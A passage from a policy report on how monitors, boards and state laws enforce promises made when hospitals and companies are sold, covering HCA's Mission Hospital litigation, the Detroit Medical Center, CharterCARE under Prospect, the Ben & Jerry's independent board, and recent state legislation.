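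| 2025 | Two possible breaches: ended or reduced services, and standing in Medicare | Another immediate jeopardy finding |

The inspectors looked at what had happened to individual patients and found that poor care had endangered 14 people in 2022 and 2023, four of whom had died, according to Mountain Xpress' *Mission Health appeals state's awarding of 26 acute care beds*. They also had a much stronger threat than the monitor did. In February 2024 Mission had a few weeks to correct the problems or lose its Medicare funding, Fierce Healthcare's *N.C. county files to join attorney general's lawsuit against HCA Healthcare's Mission* (2024) reported. The hospital corrected them and kept its funding.

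But the improvement did not last. CMS has found immediate jeopardy at Mission four times in five years, most recently in January 2026, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *AG Jackson Wins Key Arguments as HCA/Mission Hospital Case Proceeds to Trial* (2026). Each time, the hospital only had to fix the problems inspectors cited. CMS would also find it hard to carry out its threat to cut off Medicare funding, because a region's largest hospital could hardly keep running without it.

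Affiliated Monitors has gone beyond checking whether each service still exists. It treated staff reductions in 2023 as a possible breach, and for 2025 it cited "continued diminishment of access" to some services (WHQR's *Judge allows NC attorney general's lawsuit against HCA over Mission Hospital*, 2026). It also counted federal findings of immediate jeopardy as a possible breach of HCA's promise to keep its hospitals enrolled "and in good standing" in Medicare (Becker's Hospital Review's *Monitor finds noncompliance issues at HCA Mission Hospital*). This reading brings quality of care into a contract that otherwise barely covers it. HCA could answer that the hospital's standing was good enough because Medicare never stopped paying.

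The first monitor's favourable reports covered 2022, when some of the incidents that the inspectors criticised took place. Gibbins wasn't necessarily careless. If the contract requires only that an emergency department exist, HCA can comply with it even in a year when patients die from poor care.

### Must a service be adequate, or only exist?

On 31 October 2023 Stein told Dogwood that he believed HCA had broken the agreement. Under the contract, if Dogwood does not take appropriate action within 40 days of such a notice, the attorney general can enforce the promises on its behalf. Stein sued on 14 December, asking the court to make HCA restore emergency and cancer care to the level Mission provided before the sale. His successor, Jeff Jackson, took over the case in 2025, after voters elected Stein governor.

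The attorney general argues that HCA must continuously provide the listed services at or above their level at the time of the sale. He adds that a hospital in effect discontinues a service if it runs it so badly that patients cannot or will not use it. HCA says it breaks the promise only if it eliminates a service completely. In its answer to the lawsuit, HCA called the agreement "silent as to the quantity or quality of services required", according to Asheville Watchdog's *HCA, Responding to Stein Lawsuit, Says it Never Committed to Quality Care*.

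Cancer care illustrates the difference between these readings. Oncologists employed by Mission saw 128 new cancer patients in December 2022 and 10 in December 2023, after a group of cancer doctors left and another oncologist resigned. Seeing 10 new patients a month is enough under HCA's reading but a clear breach under the attorney general's main reading. Under his alternative argument, the answer depends on whether patients could still get treatment in practice.

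Both sides rely on emails from August 2018, in which Mission's chief executive, Ronald Paulus, negotiated the list with HCA. Paulus wanted the contract to say that services would stay generally consistent with what Mission offered at signing, but HCA wanted a literal list. Paulus gave way, called the concession "incredibly painful" and said he was trusting HCA to continue obvious services that the list left out. The attorney general cites the emails to show that Mission expected its services to continue much as they were, while HCA argues from them that Mission asked for a broader promise and did not get one.

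The attorney general also has some of HCA's internal documents. A checklist from the time of the sale described HCA's duty as continuing the services "currently provided" in Asheville. Mission Hospital's chief executive signed a yearly statement that the listed services had been "continuously offered".

HCA's most damaging evidence is an email from the attorney general's own office. While Stein was reviewing the sale, Jennifer Harrod, a lawyer on his team, wrote to colleagues that Mission's board thought HCA had agreed to maintain services at current levels. "That's not what the APA [asset purchase agreement] says," she added. Jackson's office now says the email is consistent with its case, because HCA promised to maintain only the listed services, not everything the hospital did. That reading is possible, but the office knew that the board's understanding differed from the contract while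 HCA still wanted Stein's approval, and it did not ask for clearer wording.

### The ruling of July 2026

In April 2025, Judge Julianna Theall Earp found the words "shall not discontinue" ambiguous. On 27 July 2026, after both sides had gathered their evidence, she ruled that the evidence conflicted too much for her to decide what the words meant without a trial.

Earp did decide what "provision" means. HCA had argued that a hospital is not a doctor and so provides a service by making space, equipment and staff available to any doctors who choose to use them. Earp held that HCA must actually make the services available to patients, and wrote that if HCA had wanted a different result, "it should have said so." For cancer care, this means HCA can't satisfy the contract with a well-equipped clinic that has no oncologist.

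The cancer claims still have to go to trial. One concerns complex treatment for adults with blood cancers. An early draft of the list included "hematology/oncology" and the final version has only "oncology", so the negotiators may have agreed to leave blood cancers out, or they may have thought "hematology" unnecessary. The other claim concerns patients starting chemotherapy, whom an oncologist has to monitor. In 2023 the hospital's chief executive texted a doctor that the hospital would not be able to start new patients from the Monday after Thanksgiving. HCA replies that an oncologist at its women's cancer centre could do the monitoring, and that the attorney general has not shown that Mission refused anyone.

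The emergency claim has a firmer basis in the contract, because the list ties emergency care to the Level II trauma programme. The American College of Surgeons, which sets the standards for trauma centres, allows no more than two patients per nurse in intensive care. Two Mission employees testified that three per nurse was common. They also described a new area of the emergency department where one or two nurses looked after 20 to 40 patients. The attorney general's expert, Kia Parsi, said the department's planned staffing was the lowest he had ever seen.

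Mission's chief nursing officer testified that intensive care exceeded the limit fewer than four times a month. HCA says the surgeons' rules tolerate some lapses, and Mission kept its Level II status throughout 2023. Jackson's office points out that the state renews that status only every four years. Earp thought a court could find that missing the ratio about 48 times a year was not "generally consistent" with the programme.

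This phrase may also weaken the attorney general's case on cancer care. The negotiators measured emergency care against an existing programme but set no such measure for oncology, which suggests that they would have specified a level of cancer care if they had meant to promise one. His alternative argument, that HCA in effect ended cancer care by making it so hard to get, looks stronger than his claim that the pre-sale level was guaranteed.

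Earp dismissed the part of the attorney general's claim that accused HCA of failing to provide round-the-clock ear, nose and throat surgery, which a Level II centre must have available. The only evidence she found was a newspaper report that seven specialists had stopped working at Mission in January 2022. The report was hearsay and did not cover 2023.

Buncombe County, where the hospital is, had tried to join the case. It said that long waits at Mission's emergency department sometimes left it with no ambulance available. According to the lawsuit, the average wait was 236 minutes, compared with 175 statewide. The court refused to let the county join in July 2024, according to WHQR's *Buncombe County can't be part of Stein's lawsuit against HCA* (2024).

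### Can the attorney general sue at all?

Earp retired days after her ruling, and the case passed to Judge Mark Davis. In October 2026 HCA tried again to have it dismissed, arguing that the attorney general has no power to enforce a deal between two private parties (Fowler, *Hospital Operator Challenges NC AG's Power Over Merger*, 2026). Jackson's office replied in November that it does have the power to sue (Price, *NC AG Defends Suit Over Alleged Hospital Quality Shortfalls*, 2026). Julie Mayfield, a state senator and a leading critic of HCA, called the company's move "grasping at straws" (North Carolina Health News, *7 years after Mission deal, HCA disputes state's authority to enforce purchase*, 2026).

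The argument resembles Judge Robles's ruling in the Santa Clara case that California's attorney general could not extend the office's powers by writing a clause. Earp's July ruling may also give HCA some support, because she called the right to enforce the agreement "a right afforded by contract, not a governmental power". But Santa Clara County had never agreed to the disputed conditions, whereas HCA signed a contract that expressly lets the attorney general enforce its promises on Dogwood's behalf. It would be odd if HCA could accept that term to get the sale approved and then escape it seven years later.

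If HCA won, Dogwood could still sue in its own name, but a new case would start very late in the ten-year term, which ends in January 2029. The existing lawsuit had taken almost three years by November 2026. HCA also disputes whether Stein gave Dogwood proper notice before suing, a question Earp did not decide.

### The Detroit Medical Center

Detroit's monitor had an easier promise to measure. Vanguard Health Systems, a for-profit chain, bought the nonprofit Detroit Medical Center at the end of 2010. Five years earlier, the centre had needed a $50 million state bailout to keep several of its institutions open. Vanguard took on $391 million of its debt and pledged $850 million in capital spending, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Vanguard Completes Acquisition of Detroit Medical Center*. A preliminary agreement divided the capital spending into $500 million for about 20 major projects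 over five years and $350 million for repairs and technology.

A new nonprofit, Legacy DMC, monitored the promises and reported to Michigan's attorney general. Legacy DMC (2019) told the attorney general that the owner had to report every year on 15 of the purchase agreement's 20 covenants, and that Legacy had to monitor seven of those 15. Tenet, the losing bidder in Kansas City, bought Vanguard in 2013 and acknowledged that it had to keep the same promises.

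Legacy spotted a shortfall in the first year. Vanguard had promised to spend $80 million on major projects in 2011 but spent $38.2 million. It put the remaining $41.8 million into escrow, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Vanguard Health Systems Falls Short in Detroit Medical Center Capital Funding*. The hospitals' buildings were delayed, but the money was already set aside. After HCA's early shortfall in Kansas City, a foundation had to litigate for years to recover the money.

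The owner passed the $850 million total in 2017. In January 2018 it agreed to put another $2.3 million into two of the hospitals, an amount that had been billed as interest on a late payment, according to the Detroit Medical Center.

Legacy had much less success with promises without a specific figure. It repeatedly asked for proof that the owner was supporting medical research but never received a convincing answer, according to *Concerns raised about quality, research support at Detroit Medical Center* in Becker's Hospital Review. It also raised concerns about declining patient care and failed inspections. Bridge Michigan reported that the owner's replies "did not allay Legacy's concerns", but that the board had no power to enforce anything.

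### What a monitor can detect and what it cannot compel

The pattern is similar in North Carolina, where Affiliated Monitors lists HCA's new hospital in Franklin and its behavioural health hospital as completed, while emergency and cancer care have stayed in dispute year after year. A monitor can check a building or a bank balance in one visit, but to detect a decline in care it needs staffing rosters, waiting times and interviews with nurses. The owner controls access to most of these.

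A right to collect such records every month would also have helped in court. The claim about ear, nose and throat surgery failed for lack of evidence, which on-call rosters from 2023 might have supplied. For this right to be effective, the contract would need a deadline for handing over records and a daily charge for missing it, because a monitor that can't enforce its requests can lose most of its review period waiting.

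Even with better records, the monitor would not know how much decline the contract allows. In Rhode Island, RSM could compare Prospect's unpaid bills with a 90-day limit, and the attorney general had a fund to draw on if Prospect exceeded it. Mission's contract could have used a similar test. For example, it could have required HCA to notify Dogwood if the number of new cancer patients stayed below 80 percent of its pre-sale level for three months, and to pay for treatment elsewhere until the number recovered. A drop from 128 patients to 10 would have triggered those duties without any argument over the word "discontinue".

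A fixed minimum can outlast the need for it, which was California hospitals' complaint about charity care requirements. HCA might also have refused to accept one or offered less money. Its lead negotiator says Mission accepted a list without "any particular levels or volume" of service, and according to Harrod's email, HCA said it would not have agreed to maintain current levels. But if HCA had refused to make a measurable promise in 2018, Mission's board would at least have known before it sold the hospitals that it was not getting the protection it expected.

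## Reserved board seats: CharterCARE in Rhode Island and Ben and Jerry's

Most conditions set requirements for the owner, but some give people loyal to the old mission a share in the owner's decisions, through board seats or a veto. Directors can respond to events nobody foresaw at closing and object before a service ends. The nonprofit that sold two Rhode Island hospitals to Prospect in 2014 kept half the seats on the hospitals' board, but no example of its directors blocking a decision has come to light.

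Directors at the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's achieved more. The company was never a charity, and no attorney general had a role in its sale. This section includes it because its 2000 merger agreement with the consumer goods company Unilever created a well-documented mission board with contractual powers. The board used those powers for about two decades, until a new parent company changed the rules on who could be a director.

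### Half the seats and 15 percent of the shares

Roger Williams Medical Center and Our Lady of Fatima Hospital formed the nonprofit CharterCARE in 2009 but kept losing money. In June 2014 Prospect paid $45 million for 85 percent of a new for-profit company that took over both hospitals, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CharterCare Health Partners, Prospect Medical Holdings finalize partnership*. The nonprofit side kept the other 15 percent, worth about $7.9 million at that price.

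Each owner appointed four of the new company's eight directors. The company's operating agreement gave the board "ultimate authority" and listed 24 decisions that needed its approval, including the strategic plan and the yearly operating and capital budgets. These decisions also needed approval from the nonprofit's directors, which gave them a veto despite the nonprofit's small stake.

But a second contract put a Prospect subsidiary in charge of daily management. The *Prospect RI Management Services Agreement* (2020) gave the manager authority over the "business, operations and assets", but said the board kept its ultimate authority. The nonprofit's directors could refuse a budget, though they depended on Prospect's managers for the information to judge it.

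The nonprofit directors' veto also covered only the local company's decisions, so they had no vote on Prospect's 2018 dividend. Thomas Hemmendinger, the court-appointed receiver winding up the nonprofit, alleged that the local companies had guaranteed loans that partly funded the dividend (Hemmendinger (2020), in *Liquidating Receiver's Objection to the Prospect Entities' Motion*). If he was right, Prospect had used the hospitals' credit to pay its owners. A clause requiring the nonprofit directors' consent to any such guarantee would have let them refuse.

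### What the directors knew

The Rhode Island Attorney General questioned four of the nonprofit's former directors under oath before letting Leonard Green leave Prospect in 2021. One of them, Joseph DiStefano, said he had not seen a financial statement from the parent company since perhaps 2014. The local company's finance chief had never seen one. Another director did not know that Prospect swept up the hospitals' cash every day.

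At least two of the four had never seen the operating agreement or were unfamiliar with it, so they may not have known what they could veto. A long-serving board member also had a paid consulting agreement with Prospect from 2018. Prospect did not tell the board about Leonard Green's planned exit until months after signing the deal, when it needed the directors to sign conflict-of-interest forms. The attorney general concluded that the board appeared to be a "rubber stamp".

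Prospect kept its 2014 promise to invest in the hospitals. Affiliated Monitors, which later monitored Mission Hospital, found that Prospect had spent $63.8 million on long-term projects, slightly more than the roughly $62 million it owed. But that promise was a condition of the state's approval, with a fixed sum and an outside monitor. One former director said the board had no role in making sure that Prospect gave the hospitals enough money.

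### How the nonprofit lost its veto

The sale left Fatima's old pension plan with the nonprofit, and in 2017 the badly underfunded plan went into receivership. Its receiver, Stephen Del Sesto, sued Prospect and the nonprofit in 2018. The nonprofit settled by agreeing to hold its 15 percent stake in trust for him. The shares tied to the community's board seats now secured a claim for pensioners, who needed money more than a say in hospital budgets.

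In March 2019 the nonprofit sued Prospect for financial records and for the investment it had promised. It also wanted more time to decide whether to use its put option, a right to sell its stake, because it could not value the option without the records. Del Sesto and Hemmendinger (2020) later asked the court to impose sanctions for what they called repeated and wilful violations of its orders.

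Hemmendinger accused the nonprofit's four directors of breaching their duties and replaced them all in July 2020. The new directors asked for recent accounts, the minutes of every board meeting since 2014 and proof that the company's liability insurance covered them. Hemmendinger told the court that by 6 October they had received one document, a conflict-of-interest policy for staff. Prospect said it feared that the new directors would pass information to the receivers who were suing it.

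Prospect's objection had some basis in law, because directors owe their duties to the company and must keep its secrets. Hemmendinger relied on Delaware cases to argue that directors appointed by one owner may promote that owner's views, for example by favouring the hospitals' long-term survival over short-term gain. He also said the new directors had accepted their duty of confidentiality. But under that duty, a director who finds a problem and cannot persuade the rest of the board may have nobody outside to tell. The operating agreement could have solved this by letting directors report to the attorney general.

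The board met only once after June 2020, in a special meeting, even though the hospitals were treating patients during a pandemic. That December, Prospect agreed to pay $27.25 million to settle the pension litigation, without admitting liability. The settlement ended the nonprofit directors' right to approve the 24 decisions, and the new directors agreed to stay away from board meetings while the courts considered the settlement. The parties also planned a buyout of the nonprofit's stake.

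The settlement helped pensioners who had a serious claim, but it ended the hospitals' local veto. The 2021 decision required Prospect to reserve 40 to 49 percent of the seats for local people, which would mean four seats on a board of nine. The local members could speak and vote, but could no longer block anything by themselves.

### The board Unilever agreed to

Unilever's lawyers designed the Ben & Jerry's board to make its bid stand out, according to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026). This is a brief in a lawsuit against Unilever, so its account of the later disputes is one-sided, but it also quotes and summarises the merger agreement's main terms:

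- The independent directors hold a majority and choose their own successors, while Unilever appoints one director.
- The board has "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand.
- It can stop the chief executive from launching products, changing product standards, approving marketing or licensing the trademark.
- Unilever cannot remove an independent director unless a majority of the independent directors ask it to in writing.
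- Unilever must consult the board in good faith before replacing the chief executive.

These powers had no end date, unlike most conditions on hospital conversions. Ronald Soiefer, then Unilever's chief counsel, said, "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock."

The brief credits the board with keeping a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, from closing, resisting cheaper ingredients, and removing genetically modified ones from the products. The company's charitable foundation received more than $68 million from Unilever over 24 years, an average of about $2.8 million a year.

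### The lawsuits and the chief executive

In 2021 Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Its independent directors had a veto over the trademark on paper, but Unilever then sold the brand's rights in the area without their consent, and they sued in July 2022. In the settlement that December, the directors accepted continued sales across Israel and the West Bank, according to The Forward's *Unilever wins pensioner shareholder case over Ben and Jerry's Israel boycott*. In return, Unilever promised to respect the board's authority and to pay $25 million to charitable causes, including $20 million over ten years to a group supporting Palestinian farmers.

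Ben and Jerry's independent board sued Unilever again in November 2024, accusing it of blocking a call for a ceasefire in Gaza and threatening to dismantle the board if the call was published. The board later alleged that Unilever had also stopped a post planned for Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025 because the post named him. Unilever denies censoring the company.

In March 2025 Unilever told the board that it planned to replace the chief executive, Dave Stever, and gave the directors four days to respond. According to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, his performance review had criticised him for giving in to the board's demands. Unilever says he resigned voluntarily. Even if the directors are right, the agreement promised them only consultation. A mission board that relies on the chief executive to carry out its decisions is in a weak position if the parent company can dismiss him.

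### The spin-off and the new rules

Unilever spun off its ice cream business in December 2025 as the Magnum Ice Cream Company and kept 19.9 percent (Marrow, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*). Within days, Magnum adopted a nine-year term limit for Ben & Jerry's directors that counted years already served. This ended the terms of three directors, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal. By 23 January 2026, six of the eight directors had left, and the other two had links to Magnum or Unilever (Bloomberg Law, *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud*, 2026).

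The directors also alleged that a new code of conduct would have given Magnum control over their personal phones and social media. They said Magnum had changed the quorum rules so the board could meet without them, and had rejected a new director they chose.

The merger agreement set one-year terms and barred the election of an "Ineligible Director", so Magnum could argue that it had removed nobody and had only set standards for who could serve. BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry's and Unilever's court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026) reports Unilever's position that the departures resulted from lawfully applying governance rules. The directors reply that the agreement contains no limit on tenure. Their reading fits the agreement as a whole better, because a ban on removing directors gives them little protection if the owner can later redefine who is eligible.

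On 21 August 2026, Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth. He held that the agreement's "plain meaning" did not let the independent directors or the foundation sue on the company's behalf, including over the appointment and removal of directors (Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026)). The directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue in their own right over payments they say Unilever missed under the 2022 settlement.

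The dismissed claims included those about political statements, according to DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026). The plaintiffs had warned that this reading would make the board's rights depend on Unilever's "self-policing". Ben & Jerry's itself might enforce those rights, but Magnum controls it.

Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors and indicated that it would replace the foundation entirely. A spokesperson said the appointments gave the company "the right governance as per the merger agreement" (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). Ben Cohen, a co-founder, said the company had added the directors improperly. The board still exists, but its critics no longer consider it independent.

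### Six points to check

The table compares the two boards on six points, which apply equally to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. The Ben & Jerry's column gives the terms from 2000 and then what happened to them.

| Point | CharterCARE | Ben & Jerry's |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the members | The nonprofit chose four of eight | Independent directors chose their successors; the company named three in 2026, and Cohen disputes their appointment |
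| Right to information | Directors received little about the parent, and the 2020 replacements received almost nothing | Depended on managers, whose contact with the board Magnum allegedly restricted |
| Staff and budget | Relied on managers working with Prospect | Relied on the company's staff, under a chief executive the parent could replace |
| Scope of the veto | 24 local decisions, but not the parent's dividend | Products, marketing and trademark, but only consultation on the chief executive |
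| Standing to sue | The nonprofit sued as a part-owner | Directors cannot sue for the company, but can bring some claims of their own |
| Protection from removal | The nonprofit could replace its directors, but lost their veto in a settlement | Removal needed a majority request, but new eligibility rules forced directors out |

The main weakness of CharterCARE's directors was a lack of information. They could have asked more questions, but the local company also appears to have had no right to see the parent's accounts, or none that anyone used. The Ben & Jerry's directors understood the dispute but lost because they were not fully protected from removal and their right to sue had gaps. A better agreement would have said that no later change to the bylaws could end a sitting director's term and that any independent director could enforce the board's powers in court.

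### The case for a single board

Magnum describes its changes as "standard corporate governance", and there is a reasonable case for them. When a mission board makes a decision, the owner bears the consequences. American shareholders sued Unilever for not telling them immediately about the West Bank decision, although a judge dismissed the case. A chief executive who has to satisfy two boards may satisfy neither, as Stever's performance review suggests. A board with evenly split seats can also deadlock, and CharterCARE's stopped meeting when its hospitals badly needed oversight.

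Directors who choose their own successors are also hard to hold accountable. Mittal joined the board in 2008, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former Ben & Jerry's Chair Sues Unilever for Defamation* (2026), and served for about 17 years. Magnum accuses her of "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" conduct, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). She says the companies are punishing her for supporting Palestinian rights. Whoever is right, only her fellow independent directors could have started her removal under the original terms.

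But a single board answers to the shareholders, and reserved seats are meant to protect people who own no shares. Unilever also understood the arrangement, because it had offered it to win the company. Drafters could reduce the problems by limiting the veto to a few decisions, such as closing an emergency department or guaranteeing a parent's debts, and by sending deadlocks to an arbitrator with a short deadline. A term limit in the 2000 agreement would have addressed part of Magnum's complaint without letting the owner decide, 25 years later, which directors had to leave.

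## Laws that states passed after hospital owners failed

An attorney general's condition binds a particular owner for a set number of years, and only if the deal needed approval. A statute can cover every hospital in the state, including ones like Nashoba in Massachusetts, which Steward bought from another for-profit company. Massachusetts and Connecticut have passed such laws since Steward and Prospect collapsed, and Rhode Island had already strengthened its own in 2019. These laws give officials more information and make it harder to sell hospital buildings, but none caps an owner's debts or dividends.

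### What passed and what stalled

Massachusetts Governor Maura Healey signed *Bill H.5159* on 8 January 2025, and it took effect that April. Earlier versions would have limited the debts of some investor-backed companies and banned certain private equity investments, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. Legislators left both provisions out of the final act.

Rhode Island made its main changes to the Hospital Conversion Act before Prospect's bankruptcy. Providence Business News' *General Assembly passes changes to strengthen Hospital Conversion Act* reports that legislators were responding to the failure of Fatima's old pension plan. In June 2026 the state passed a one-year law that lets officials use a faster review when a hospital is in insolvency proceedings, according to *An Act Relating to Health and Safety* (2026) on the bill tracker FastDemocracy.

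Connecticut followed in May 2026 with a ban on hospital sale-leasebacks that starts on 1 July 2027 (law firm Robinson+Cole, *Connecticut Heightens Scrutiny of Private Equity in Healthcare*, 2026). From February 2027, hospitals must also attest every year that no private equity firm controls them or interferes with clinical decisions. According to FastDemocracy, a separate bill to keep property investors from gaining operational control of hospitals had not passed by April 2026.

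Pennsylvania, where Prospect closed the Crozer hospitals, has not passed a comparable law. Its House voted 121 to 82 in June 2025 for House Bill 1460, which would let the attorney general go to court to block health care deals "against the public interest" (WHYY, *Pennsylvania lawmakers move to regulate private equity deals in health care*). Supporters had already agreed to exclude nonprofits and to raise the review threshold from $5 million to $10 million (Skilled Nursing News, *Private Equity Influence in Nursing Homes at Center of Stalled State Bill*, 2025). The nursing home lobby also wanted an exemption (Caruso, *Nursing home industry fights additional oversight of Wall Street acquisitions*, 2025). The bill went to a Senate committee on 18 June 2025 and was still there in May 2026. An earlier version died in the Senate in 2024 (Spotlight PA, 2025). Another attempt, House Bill 2115, went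 to a House committee in January 2026 (Foley & Lardner, *Pennsylvania Bill Would Expand Attorney General Oversight of Health Care Transactions*, 2026).

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws in October 2025. Senate Bill 351 bars private equity groups and hedge funds from interfering with the professional judgment of doctors and dentists, and Assembly Bill 1415 requires such investors to notify a state agency of some health care deals. Neither law lets the attorney general block a for-profit owner from reselling a hospital. In 2024, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required the attorney general's consent to many private equity deals in health care.

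### The parent company's accounts

Massachusetts now requires hospitals to file audited accounts for their major investors, their landlords and their parent's operations in other states. The law counts any private equity company with a financial interest in the hospital as a major investor, along with anyone else who owns more than 10 percent. The state's health data agency can demand quarterly reports from organisations with private equity investment. A hospital that has not filed its reports cannot get or renew its licence.

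These rules would have applied to Steward in 2015, when it was eight months late with its accounts. They would also have given officials the information about Prospect that CharterCARE's directors in Rhode Island never had, although the accounts go to the state, not to a hospital's own board.

Better financial reporting would not have solved the main problem with Steward, because the attorney general's office already knew in 2015 how weak Steward's finances were. The act sets no minimum cash balance and doesn't require an owner to put in money when its hospitals run short. Rhode Island's 2021 conditions on Prospect went further by requiring the company to send its hospitals cash when bills went unpaid for more than 90 days.

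Connecticut's attestation covers control of a hospital but not its solvency. Prospect could not have signed it truthfully in 2016, when Leonard Green owned most of the company. After 2021, when two Prospect executives held the shares, Prospect might have been able to sign it truthfully, even though the hospitals still bore the cost of the earlier dividends.

### Fines and the gain from a breach

Massachusetts used to fine late filers $1,000 a week, up to a cap. The fine can now reach $25,000 a week, with no cap on the total, according to the Joint Committee on Health Care Financing's *Section by Section Summary* (2024). It starts two weeks after the agency sends a written warning. If Steward had received that warning on the day its 2014 accounts were due, eight months of delay would have cost it up to about $825,000, or about four hours of its revenue at the time.

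Rhode Island's changes appear in two sections of the Rhode Island General Assembly's *The Hospital Conversions Act*. The old terms come from Justia's 2015 and 2016 editions of the act.

| | Before the 2019 amendments | After |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring after a deal | 3 years | 5 years |
| Buyers that the state monitors | For-profit | For-profit and nonprofit |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $2 million |
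| Who imposes it | Superior Court | Health director or attorney general, after a hearing |
| Possible prison term | Up to 5 years | None |

The amendments also added the right to seek immediate relief in court, which Neronha used against Prospect.

To see whether a $2 million fine would deter an owner, suppose Rhode Island's law had applied when Steward closed Quincy Medical Center in Massachusetts. Closing it about 45 months early saved Steward roughly $75 million, at $20 million a year:

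- One maximum fine: $2 million, or 2.7 percent of the savings.
- Savings left after the fine: $73 million.

The fine equals about five weeks of the hospital's losses. Even if the health director and the attorney general had each imposed the maximum fine, Steward would have kept $71 million. This estimate leaves out closing costs, but only very large ones would change the result.

Fining an owner $2 million for each of the 45 months of early closure would bring the total to $90 million. The penalty section doesn't specify whether a continuing breach counts as one violation or many, so an owner could contest monthly fines. Officials can also use the section to suspend a hospital's licence or stop it from admitting patients. Those powers could deter an owner that wants to stay in business, but not one that is trying to close.

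The state's health department has used the act to fine Prime Healthcare $1 million. Prime had moved its two Rhode Island hospitals into its charitable foundation without permission, which saved it millions of dollars a year in property taxes, The Public's Radio reported. The fine may have been less than one year's tax savings. The department called it its largest fine in at least 30 years, according to Nagle's *Prime Healthcare Fined $1 Million by Rhode Island Department of Health*.

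Massachusetts also made investors liable for a company's fraud against the state, such as billing for treatment it never gave, if they know about the fraud and don't disclose it within 60 days. A firm like Cerberus could therefore be liable for a hospital chain's false bills. The law would not have made Cerberus liable for closing Quincy, because breaking a promise to keep a hospital open is not by itself a false claim.

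### How long monitoring lasts

Rhode Island's old three-year period would have ended in June 2017 for Prospect's purchase of the two hospitals. A five-year period would have lasted until June 2019 and covered the $457 million dividend of 2018. The act allows a condition that for-profit buyers report the profits they pay to owners. With that condition, officials might have learned of the dividend sooner, but the condition would not have stopped the payment.

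The extra two years mattered less for Prospect's 2021 ownership change. Neronha sued within three years of approving it, so the old period would have been long enough. Prospect filed for bankruptcy three and a half years after the approval, but by then the escrow fund was the hospitals' best protection.

In Massachusetts, the Health Policy Commission, which oversees health care costs, can demand data for five years after each "material change", such as a merger, a sale-leaseback or a change of control involving a major investor. Under this rule, Steward's 2016 sale-leaseback could have started a new period just after the attorney general's monitoring ended. Cerberus's exit in 2020 could have started another, which would still have been running when Steward went bankrupt in 2024. The commission could have followed Steward's decline, but the data requirement would not have given it the power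 to stop that decline.

### Selling the hospital's buildings

The Massachusetts act bars the state from licensing an acute care hospital that leases its main campus from a real estate investment trust, a company that owns property and distributes most of its income to investors. Steward's landlord, Medical Properties Trust, is one. Had this rule applied to the 2016 deal, Steward could not have sold its main hospital buildings to the trust and then renewed the hospitals' licences.

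The Massachusetts act exempts any hospital that was already leasing its main campus from a real estate investment trust on 1 April 2024, and the exemption passes to later owners. Without it, the state might have had to refuse licences to the buyers trying to rescue Steward's hospitals. But the exemption also denies the new protection to hospitals that Steward had already placed under such leases. The ban does not cover other kinds of landlord, as InvestmentNews' *Massachusetts moves to limit REITs' hospital ownership* (2024) pointed out while the legislature was debating it. A private equity fund could buy the buildings and charge the same rent.

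The owner must give the state 60 days' notice of any sale-leaseback that the licensing ban does not cover. The Health Policy Commission can then start a longer review if the deal is likely to affect competition or the state's target for health spending. The risk that rent will bankrupt the hospital is not a ground for that review. The commission can delay a deal during its review but cannot prohibit it. If the attorney general sues over the deal under another law, the parties must wait for the court's judgment.

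Connecticut prohibits the sale and leaseback of a hospital's main campus. Fierce Healthcare's *New Connecticut private equity law bans hospital sale-leasebacks* calls the ban the first in any state. It would have blocked at least part of Prospect's 2019 deal in Connecticut, but not the 2018 borrowing that paid for the dividend. Lenders might have offered Prospect less then if they had known it could not repay them by selling hospitals. Still, the ban does not stop an owner from mortgaging valuable buildings and paying the cash to its shareholders.

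Owners also have more than a year after the law's signing before the ban starts. The bill originally set the start date at 1 October 2026, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 196* (2026), but the final version delayed it by nine months.

### Notice before a closure

The Massachusetts act requires 90 days' notice before a hospital closes or ends an essential service. The state already had a 90-day rule when Steward announced the Quincy closure on shorter notice. The health department must hold a hearing and can demand a plan for patients to get care elsewhere, but this section of the act gives it no power to make the owner keep the hospital open.

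A failing hospital may also be unable to stay open for the ninety-day notice period. Delaware County Memorial in Pennsylvania ran short of staff within weeks despite an injunction, and St. Vincent in California avoided a similar notice rule in bankruptcy.

A more useful provision gives officials warning before an owner decides to close a hospital. A company that leases medical equipment to a hospital must tell the health department at least 60 days before repossessing anything needed for patient care. The hospital must report a repossession, or a threat of one, within a day. These reports could reveal a cash shortage months before a closure notice. Officials would still have missed much of the trouble at Prospect's Rhode Island hospitals, however, because unpaid suppliers could put pressure on them without repossessing anything.

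### Would the rules drive investors away?

Hospitals and business groups object that weak hospitals need outside money and that these laws make it harder to find. Pennsylvania's hospital association warned legislators that House Bill 1460 could discourage partnerships meant to preserve access to care (HAP's *State House Passes Health Care Mergers and Acquisitions Bill* (2025)). In a memo, the state's chamber of commerce called the review duplicative and costly (Lesher's *Oppose H.B. 1460* (2025)). State representative Kathy Rapp argued that limits on private equity would push independent hospitals to join larger systems that can afford a long review (Pennsylvania House Republicans' *Rapp Opposes Bill that Could Further Limit Health Care Access*).

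The objection is stronger for some rules than for others. Filing accounts costs little compared with the price of a hospital, and a state may be better off without an investor who would walk away over it. A ban on selling buildings costs investors more. Cerberus was the only buyer that would take over Caritas on acceptable terms in 2010, and it might have offered less if it had known that Steward would be barred from selling the property, which later brought in more than $1 billion. Caritas had no other obvious way to fund its pensions. Legislators who ban sale-leasebacks should therefore expect some hospitals to need public money or to close sooner.

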